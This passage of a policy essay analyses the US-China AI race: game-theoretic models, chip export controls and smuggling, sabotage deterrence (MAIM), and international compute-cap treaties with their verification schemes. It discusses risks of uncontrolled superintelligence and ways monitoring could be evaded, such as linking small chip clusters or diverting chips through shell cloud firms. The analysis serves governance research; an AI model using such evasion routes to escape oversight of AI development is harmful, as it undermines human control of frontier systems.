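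Ash is wrong about the 50 percent threshold, unless catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. How bad losing is doesn't affect the threshold, because if both sides really stop, nobody loses. But Ash is right that losing matters, because it affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it must be at least 71 percent sure. Governments that are more afraid of losing to each other therefore need better verification.

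### RAND's model and the approach of AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives a rule for telling the two games apart. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

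If the gain is larger than the loss from the added danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt. With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 5 percent, the gain is 27, so the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the loss exceeds 27. The RAND report and the LessWrong post have opposite titles but agree that either game is possible.

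Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, each country earns a return from ordinary AI progress. In a version where each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, both can hold back if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is a country's return per round when both are careful, and F is its return when it accelerates alone.

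Suppose c is 20, so that the prize exceeds the danger by 7. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries will avoid racing only if the payoff per round is about 0.8 higher for being careful than for accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, the payoff has to be 7 higher, so restraint gets much harder as AGI approaches.

If c is 37, the danger exceeds the prize by 10, and the approach of AGI discourages acceleration instead. When AGI has only a 1 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will accelerate for an extra return of just over 0.1 per round. The return needed rises to 1.1 at 10 percent and to 10 at 50 percent. So while AGI is far away, ordinary profits can drive a race that everyone knows will become dangerous, but once it is close, the danger becomes a reason to stop. Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could therefore lead governments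 to accelerate or to stop, depending on how dangerous they think such systems are.

In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish anyone who cheats. Abraham and colleagues analyze an agreement in which both countries accelerate permanently if either accelerates once. This threat can sustain cooperation while AGI is still distant, provided that each country can detect cheating. But it is weak near the end of the race, because a country that gets AGI in the same round it cheats no longer has to fear the punishment.

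### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player, but in the United States companies mostly set the pace. A company that cares only about its own profits gains almost nothing from a competitor's safe win, so its v is close to 0. The American government might be nearly indifferent between two American winners, which would put its v close to 1. In the illustrative example, the companies would be tempted to race each other at any risk up to 53 percent, while their government would want them to hold back at any risk above 10 percent. Two governments could therefore be in a stag hunt with each other while the companies within each country are in a prisoner's dilemma.

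Economists have begun to model the companies directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Much like countries in the simpler models, the firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The same paper cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

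Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, but they model a different situation. Their teams choose once and can't make agreements, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down for as long as others do, which requires seeing what the others are doing. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger of a race that nobody is trying to stop, but it may also make a race harder to stop.

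Acceleration might not even help a country win. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that would slow the country down. They also mention that coming second might be an advantage, as it would be for Mueller's "fast follower".

Sabotage could change the payoffs more than anything else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. In the illustrative example, suppose the threat of sabotage cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 95 to 70 percent. With v at 0.4, racing would then stop being tempting at a risk of 23 percent instead of 35 percent.

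A country can sabotage a rival that is holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential risks that build up over time.

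## Policies for staying ahead

A government whose main fear is losing the race will want a bigger lead. It can try to slow China down, help American companies go faster, or threaten to stop any rival that gets too close to superintelligence. It also has to decide how to use the lead, since some advocates want to use it to dominate and others want to give up part of it to allow more time for safety work.

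### How export controls work

The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts sales of the machines that make the densest chips, so that China can't easily produce its own. In 2023 it extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, to keep them from buying chips through offices abroad.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on some chip exports to China and Macau in January 2026. Officials had refused these sales by default, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets them decide case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller can send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, which could still be a very large number for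 a popular chip.

The November 2026 rule restricts the renting of Nvidia's best chips by Chinese companies, which couldn't buy them but could still use them over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several buildings.

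In theory, the controls work because a developer needs chips to train models, try out new ideas and serve customers, whose payments buy more chips. A developer without enough chips has to do less of all three, and should fall further behind each year.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the 2022 H100. Huawei will therefore produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because its manufacturer can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

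Other estimates are similar. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites figures that put Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if China loses access to foreign memory chips.

But Chinese developers don't depend only on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled and rented chips, and estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. Most of that comes from Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad, so the November rule affects one of China's two main sources.

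Smuggling is the third problem for the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips disappear from legitimate supply chains and how many turn up on China's grey market, where selling them is legal. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power, but the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations, most of them unproven, account for nearly 300,000.

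660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's computing power, but it is about as much as xAI had at the time. It would therefore be enough to equip one serious competitor if somebody could gather it in one place. That would be difficult because much of the known trade consists of small orders.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how a buyer could get around the rules. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts that Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore-based owner in November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened the controls. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later acquired billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence because, on paper, Megaspeed wasn't Chinese. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen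 Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

The November rule requires licences for chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned customers. McGuire points out that the controls still don't stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass further restrictions by the end of the year. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the limits on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

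### Why the lead is still months

China is about four years behind in chips but only six to nine months behind in models. If chips were all that mattered, the gap in models would be much larger. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference. Distillation explains some more, and US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. The chip shortage also gives Chinese labs a strong reason to use their computing power more efficiently, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts credit them with doing so.

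US export controls on chips haven't produced a steadily growing lead over China, but they may have kept that lead from disappearing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to America's position and wants them tightened. His company benefits when Chinese competitors are short of chips, but his claim is plausible because Chinese developers themselves complain about the shortage. Nobody can observe what those developers would have built with unlimited chips.

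Nvidia mainly objects that the controls create a protected market for its Chinese rivals. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures for the first half of the year that seem to support this. More sales give Huawei more money for research, but its biggest constraint is manufacturing, and it can't sell more chips than its factories can make. Beijing has also restricted imports of some Nvidia chips, so Nvidia wouldn't necessarily win the market back if the American controls were lifted.

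The chip controls could matter much more once AI does most AI research. Every automated researcher needs chips to run on, so a country with several times the computing power could run several times as many. A lead in chips may therefore widen the gap between countries' models more during an intelligence explosion than it had by 2026. This possibility is the best argument for the controls, and it might also be what frightens Beijing most about them.

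### The lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. In 2024 he argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, but a two-year lead could leave enough. With the longer lead, the country could slow down as it neared superintelligence, put more people and chips into safety research, and still finish first.

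How much time could American companies spend today? Call the lead L and the reserve they want to keep R, both in months. Let h be the share of Chinese progress that is homegrown and would continue if American progress stopped. During a complete American halt, China would close the gap by h months every month, so the halt could last

(L − R) / h months.

Working at half speed would give the same amount of extra time, spread over twice as long. With a reserve of three months, the possible halts are:

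| American lead | All Chinese progress homegrown | 70% homegrown | 50% homegrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1.4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 30 months | 42 months |

The first row uses the smallest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would allow a five-month halt if all Chinese progress were homegrown.

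The first column is probably the most accurate for a short halt. Chinese developers who copy American models could keep copying those already on sale, and would run out of things to learn only as they caught up. So on current estimates, the United States could halt for about three to six months before losing its lead. That is long enough to run more tests and fix a known fault, but counting on solving alignment in that time would be optimistic unless AI can do much of the work.

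The American lead over China could also shrink when it is needed most. If AI tripled the speed of Chinese research, China would close a six-month gap in two months. Stealing the leading model could close it in a day. But American companies would probably automate their research first, and might build a much larger lead before they had to decide whether to slow down.

Time spent on safety can't also be used to get further ahead. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Someone who wants that kind of superiority will already consider a six-month lead far too small, and will be reluctant to give up any of it for safety.

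### Who would spend the lead

The United States is ahead of China, but no single American company can use that lead to slow down, because its American rivals would overtake it long before China did. The country could use its lead this way only if the leading American companies slowed down together or the government made them.

Even a single American developer might not slow down to use its lead for safety research. It would always be tempted to save the lead for later, when the models are more dangerous and also more useful for that research, but nobody can be sure when the last good moment to slow down has arrived. The developer might also doubt that its lead was real. General Groves kept the Manhattan Project going at full speed after British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no progress, and an American president who suspected a secret Chinese project might reason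 the same way.

It would help if companies agreed in advance to slow down when a model showed dangerous abilities on a particular test, or when AI was doing a certain share of their research. The agreement would need outside inspectors and a penalty for ignoring it, because companies would face the most pressure to reinterpret it when it required them to slow down.

### A government-led project

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of building superintelligence, and thinks it should. He doesn't trust a startup to protect the world's most important military secret, or to decide by itself what to do with it. Officials could bring the leading laboratories together under strict security. The companies might remain private and work for the government, much like defence contractors.

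If the United States had only one project, its managers could decide how to use the country's lead. They could pause for three months without being overtaken by another American laboratory. They could also put all of the project's computing power into the most promising work, instead of letting several companies duplicate one another's experiments.

But a project set up to beat China might never use its freedom to stop. Its managers would owe their budget and authority to the race, and secrecy would keep outsiders from learning that it was time to stop. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would also concentrate power in very few hands and look threatening to Beijing. At present, a lab's employees can warn the public and outside researchers can test its models, but a secret national project would lose most of these safeguards.

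There are practical obstacles too. Private companies spend far more on AI than the government does, so Congress would have to match an enormous sum or take control of what the companies have built. Merging rival laboratories could cut months from the lead it was meant to protect, especially if foreign researchers couldn't get security clearances or some of the best staff quit.

The government could get some of the benefits of running the laboratories without taking them over. It could set security standards, help defend against foreign spies and require every frontier developer to slow down under the same conditions. Companies would still compete, but none would be at a disadvantage because it alone had slowed down.

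### Lighter regulation

Supporters of lighter regulation argue that compliance takes time away from building better models. If a review delays a product, the company earns less and buys fewer chips. Small developers may give up, which would leave the country with fewer good ideas. Fifty different state laws would also be harder to follow than one federal law.

The argument works best for rules about construction. Power and data centres limit how much computing an American company can use, so faster permits could add directly to the lead. The argument is weaker for safety rules, because a developer can keep training its next model while a test before release delays sales. The test also delays when Chinese developers can start distilling the new model's answers, so it might even help the United States stay ahead.

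A safety rule that slowed training itself would use up some of the lead. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the lead is for. If Aschenbrenner is right that the country should use part of it to work on alignment, a law that made all American developers wait would be one of the few ways to do so.

Amodei wants rules modelled on those for aviation. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. America's advantage in chips is probably large enough to keep it ahead despite the delay. An accident that turned the public against AI might delay it far longer.

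### Deterrence by sabotage

All these policies assume that the leader's rivals will let it finish. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, starts from the assumption that they won't. Two months before it appeared, Alexandr Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, so none would have much reason to try. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

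The threats would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist anyway, which governments should learn to keep stable, and denies that it is calling for any of these threats. Under such a system, a state could keep a lead in ordinary AI but couldn't use that lead to rush to build superintelligence.

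The threat works only if a state can tell in time that its rival is close to superintelligence, stop the project, and do so without starting a war.

Detecting a rival's attempt to build superintelligence may be the hardest part. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance this year that a rival is about to build it, and that intelligence agencies would catch 90 percent of attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 32 percent chance of being right. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not about to build superintelligence, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

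The second condition has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But these are weak evidence for MAIM because none of the targets could do the same in return, so there was no mutual deterrence. Sabotage didn't stop North Korea from getting the bomb, and Germany had already decided that a bomb project would probably fail. A few months' delay might matter more in AI, where the whole lead is a few months, but the attacker would probably have to strike repeatedly.

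Escalation is the third problem. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack preventively, and its target could reasonably call that an act of war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubted that states could see one another's progress clearly enough, or agree on what would justify an attack. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that states would need to draw the line earlier, well before a system was close to improving itself out of control.

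Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines. Cold War leaders lived with considerable ambiguity, and governments could reduce it by telling each other what they wouldn't tolerate. That is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but it is less convincing about false alarms. If a warning system wrongly reported missiles in flight, the mistake would be clear within minutes when none arrived, whereas a mistaken belief about a secret AI project could last for years.

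Better security makes the MAIM strategy, in which states deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to be this well protected, so a government that followed both his advice and the MAIM strategy would be working against itself. It could stop spies from stealing its models and still let foreign inspectors see how large its projects were, but few governments would find that easy.

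I doubt anyone should rely on MAIM as a plan.

A government that seems close to a decisive advantage creates a real danger, because its rivals have a reason to strike while they still can. The incentive is strongest for a rival that is falling behind and expects its chances of stopping the leader's project to get worse.

### Policies that also guard against catastrophe

Someone who fears catastrophe more than a Chinese victory would reject a crash programme to build superintelligence first, and most proposals to weaken safety rules. But they could support several of the other policies, most clearly protecting models from theft. If a model were stolen, the United States would lose its lead, and another developer, perhaps a careless one, would have a system that nobody fully controls.

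Policies for staying ahead should also include mandatory testing and a plan for using the lead, since both would give American developers a reason to stop that doesn't depend on their goodwill. Deterrence would help if it slowed both countries, as *Against racing to AGI* predicts, but it could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

Export controls are harder to judge. They keep some developers away from the frontier and give the rest more time, which reduces the danger if American companies use that time to be careful. If they use it to go faster, the controls do little for safety and give China another reason to race. Amodei would link chip access to safety through a coalition of democracies that share chips, coordinate their safety rules, and admit other countries that meet the same standards. Chinese developers would then have an incentive to be careful, which a permanent chip ban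 can't give them.

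## Policies for limiting every country

A coalition of democracies could reward careful Chinese developers with chips, but American companies would still be building superintelligence. People who think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as dangerous if Americans built it will want a limit that binds every country, including the United States. They would value the American lead mainly because it gives the United States time to negotiate and something to trade. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI and report incidents to each other, but they set no limit on what anyone may build.

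*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power developers may use to train a model, and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. More recent proposals differ on whether to stop AI progress, slow it down, or only prepare to pause it when it becomes dangerous.

### Three designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest policy. The draft agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

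The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developers would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and would face no restrictions on training below that. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times as many operations as it allows. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect.

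The United States and China would run the agreement together and press every other country to join. Scher and colleagues think a pact between those two alone would last only until somebody else caught up, probably in a couple of years. A violator would face sanctions first, and if those failed, member states could disrupt its project by other means.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting AI keep improving, but slowly. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend this plan but don't expect it to happen. Companies make all their AI research public, so dozens of them in several countries catch up with the leaders and nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate. Each country can also destroy computing power that the other has added since the deal, for instance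 with kill switches, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it, but they would still have the knowledge from ten years of published research.

The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a much smaller commitment. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when that moment had come, guided by technical tests and economic data. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't use the time to steal models.

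| | MIRI draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research on more capable AI | The speed of AI progress | All frontier development, for one month |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then everyone else | The United States and China, with companies in other countries taking part | The United States, and any country that also pauses |
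| How others check | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | Chip tracking, auditors, published research | Mostly left open |
| What happens to a violator | Sanctions, then disruption of its project | Its rival destroys computing power added since the deal | It can't attend the convention |

MacAskill's convention would be the easiest to start, because the United States could promise a one-month pause on its own and would still be ahead when it ended. MacAskill also expects that by then people would understand the danger better and have more capable AI to advise them. But a month is very little time, given that negotiating the law of the sea treaty took nine years. The panel might also call the pause too late, after AI research had begun to accelerate out of control, or so early that politicians lost interest. If the convention did agree to limit AI, somebody would still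 have to write rules like those in the MIRI draft.

The MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A disagree most sharply over research. The MIRI draft would ban it because better algorithms make small numbers of chips dangerous. Plan A would publish it because openness exposes dangerous practices and stops one company from secretly pulling ahead. Publishing everything is safe only if inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

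### How to check compliance

Frontier training needs many chips, so both designs begin by finding them. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Investigators could trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, then use surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

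That looks optimistic. ChinaTalk estimates that the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000. Yet Epoch AI estimated that China alone had between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled chips. Investigators would do better with the Chinese government's help, but then they would be relying on the government whose cheating they were meant to detect.

The next step is to monitor the chips. Under Plan A, the two countries would move them to licensed data centres, and each would send auditors to the other's. The MIRI draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one small cluster isn't much use to a cheater. But someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters could finish in about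 two weeks.

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can run on a small group. Inspectors could therefore measure or restrict the traffic between groups of chips. They could also rerun random samples of a company's declared work and check whether the results match.

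Training is harder to distinguish from serving customers than it used to be, because a growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, a lot like it does for customers. So inspectors would want more than one method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. A cheater who fooled one would still have to fool the others. Each country would also need to be sure that the other's devices and inspectors weren't stealing its models.

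Monitoring chips cannot detect new ideas, so governments would have to monitor people to enforce a research ban. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could easily abuse these powers, but argue that an aligned superintelligence would put far more power into the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

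Much of the technology isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer has recommended grants to groups developing tools for monitoring data centres, puts those tools one to two years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that countries could pause without them, but would probably have to switch data centres off and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let countries turn the data centres back on for permitted work. The missing technology therefore mainly raises the cost of a pause, but that cost would be enormous, because companies would have to leave their chips idle and customers would lose the models they rely on.

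Even perfect inspection can't stop a country from expelling the inspectors and starting to train AI. Because the MIRI draft leaves existing chips intact, a country that openly broke the agreement might need little time. Scher and colleagues considered having every country dismantle its chips and chip factories, which could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

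### Better algorithms need fewer chips

A limit on computing power holds AI back only until developers can get the same results with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to keep the same capability out of reach, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year, and eventually ordinary home computers.

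In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. About 25,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. The 300,000 H100s that Plan A's investigators might miss could do it in about eight days if somebody gathered them in one place.

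The time a limit buys depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Starting from a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026:

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 18 | 23 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At the threefold rate, developers could legally train something like a 2026 Claude model within about four years, although MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Those models aren't superintelligent, so four years isn't an estimate of the time until a catastrophe. But a model that can do AI research could speed up the search for better algorithms. Algorithms can also improve in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

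These figures help explain the research ban. As an illustration, if a ban reduced the yearly improvement to 1.3-fold, the same ceiling would hold for 18 years. Without a research ban, a limit on training runs might achieve very little. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though its forecasters think this is a slight underestimate.

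Plan A has the opposite problem, because it publishes the algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was safe only if inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them, and that Kaplan's figure put unmonitored clusters uncomfortably close to that size. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models needn't include the strongest ones, and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He is right that the dangerous models' computing needs are what matter, but at a threefold yearly improvement, a threefold difference would be made up in one year.

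Anthropic has already changed its advice on domestic rules, and since June has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations to train"). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as computing power.

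One policy would limit a result of training instead of the computing power used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer with a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner, so it couldn't use efficiency to get around the rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need to see inside a company's training process, which is much harder than counting its chips.

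### The atomic energy plan of 1946

The nearest precedent is the American plan to put atomic energy under international control. A committee that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, prepared the first version in March 1946. The committee concluded that inspection alone wouldn't work, because a country could use the same uranium and plants for power or bombs. It proposed instead that an international authority own or manage the mines and every dangerous plant. A country that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

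Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet consent.

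The plan failed because of disagreements about who had to give something up first and who could punish violators, before anyone tested whether inspectors could catch them. A better order of steps might not have saved it, because Stalin was already building a bomb and was reluctant to let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. The Americans also tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the negotiations.

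No country yet has a superintelligence to surrender, which would give negotiators of an AI agreement one advantage. The United States and China could stop on the same day. But the United States has most of the chips and the better models, and an agreement would have to settle what happens to that lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that sharing a danger doesn't settle this. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might never accept. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman is right that better monitoring can't solve this, and the two governments would have to bargain over it. The scenario gives them until 2029, but the AI Futures Project's own forecasts now point to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

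MIRI's draft would also revive the dispute over the veto. It puts the United States and China in charge, so neither country could expect the council to punish it for cheating. If one did cheat, the other would have to respond on its own, with sanctions, sabotage or worse. Enforcement between them would therefore look much like the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

### How much one country can do alone

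A treaty could take years, so it matters how much safety the United States can get alone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The main proposals in the November essay are for American law, including a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei also wants coordination with China and continued export controls.

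Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports much of this but thinks it falls well short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland mainly objects to the suggestion that the right choices can make the risk "very small" with little help from other countries. Lifland and colleagues think reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require China's cooperation. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down.

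Modelling of domestic rules suggests that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but delays of that size fit within an American lead of six to nine months.

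The American lead is too short to allow a delay of several years. If 70 percent of Chinese progress is homegrown and the United States wants to keep a three-month lead in reserve, it would need a 45-month lead to halt for five years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a unilateral American pause.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If AI can do most of the safety research in a few months, American rules might be enough to protect Americans from American systems. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because an early system may not be capable enough to solve alignment and a more capable one may not be safe to trust. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the problem also supports Lifland's side. Nobody has shown that it will take many years,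 but a government that wants the risk to be very small can't assume it will take only months.

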